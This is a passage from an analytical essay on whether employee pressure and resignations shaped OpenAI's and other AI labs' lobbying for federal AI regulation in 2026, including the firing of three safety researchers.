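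But Nolan reported that the hack appeared to have caused widespread alarm inside the labs as well as outside. If researchers then pressed executives to accept regulation, the hack and the staff both contributed to any change in the company's position, and a forecaster can't separate their effects.

The approaching elections may have made OpenAI keener to act quickly. The company had been planning around them since at least January, when Lehane published policy proposals for candidates of both parties (Jones, 2026, *OpenAI lays out policy roadmap for US midterm elections*). If OpenAI expected the next Congress to be tougher, it would have wanted a law from the current one, and Lehane did ask Congress to finish before it adjourned. This is only an inference, since there is no record of OpenAI reasoning this way. Public opinion probably mattered too, but it had favoured more regulation for some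 time, so it doesn't explain why OpenAI acted in that particular week.

Events in Congress explain the timing better. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were drafting a bill, and that AI companies were already giving congressional staff feedback. Anthropic had been promoting its own federal plan since June. If OpenAI had stayed out, Anthropic, its main rival, would have had more influence over the rules for both companies. People close to the companies told Curi that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and were trying to shape it.

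A much smaller share of staff signed the July letter at Google than at OpenAI, and Google has had no public revolt like OpenAI's over a leader's donations. Yet Google also went from opposing SB 1047 in 2024 to proposing yearly outside audits under a federal scheme in 2026. Since both companies moved in the same direction but only OpenAI faced strong pressure from its staff, shared causes probably explain much of the movement.

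OpenAI would therefore probably have backed some federal law that autumn even if its researchers had kept quiet, though their speaking up may have made it do so sooner or more enthusiastically. Three weeks after endorsing the staff letter, however, OpenAI asked Massachusetts to drop its bill's requirement for evaluations every 120 days. Nobody has published how OpenAI's employees felt about that bill, so it isn't clear whether the company overruled them or most of them agreed.

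### Does it help to leave?

Coxon had trained models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Hopkins (2026) reports in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* that Coxon wrote "Neither company is acting responsibly" in a post that had 104 million views by the next day. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan.

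David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October. Digital Market Reports wrote that he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

OpenAI dismissed three other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, as The Wall Street Journal first reported on October 1. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

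The researchers denied mishandling information. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, the nonprofit it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face hack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

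Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't said exactly what the researchers shared. Neither side has said the dispute is about a bill, but it could still affect lobbying indirectly. In a letter to OpenAI's safety committees on October 8, the three researchers wrote that the company's messages about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). If so, employees will find it harder to argue against a lobbying position from inside the company, even if the firings were justified.

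On the same day, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The worry is that if employees follow his advice, the companies will lose the people most likely to object to what they do. Their replacements will have joined knowing why the others left, so they will probably object less.

OpenAI's history gives this worry some support. After several safety researchers left in 2024, former employee Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that the communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over which research was appropriate to publish. Windows Central reported that an economist, Tom Cunningham, later left, saying his research team was becoming the company's "de facto advocacy arm". Kwon rejected the criticism. In the year after the 2024 departures, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws and opposed SB 53. But it had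 opposed SB 1047 while some of those researchers were still leaving, so their presence hadn't guaranteed a friendlier stance on regulation.

But a company has little reason to take threats to leave seriously if nobody ever leaves. A resignation can also make the remaining employees more willing to speak, as several of Coxon's colleagues did, and it can reach people who wouldn't hear an internal argument. Gold reported that Coxon's warnings had startled some lawmakers into paying attention. Any effect the warnings had on Anthropic's lobbying is much harder to see. The draft bill that leaked the following month was weaker than the framework the company had published in June.

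Both views may be right over different periods. A prominent resignation hurts a company immediately, because it loses a scarce researcher and has to answer difficult questions from politicians and the remaining staff. Over the next few years, the company can hire people who are more comfortable with its policies. Staff would then have the most influence over lobbying while many of them are credibly threatening to leave, and less after those employees had left.
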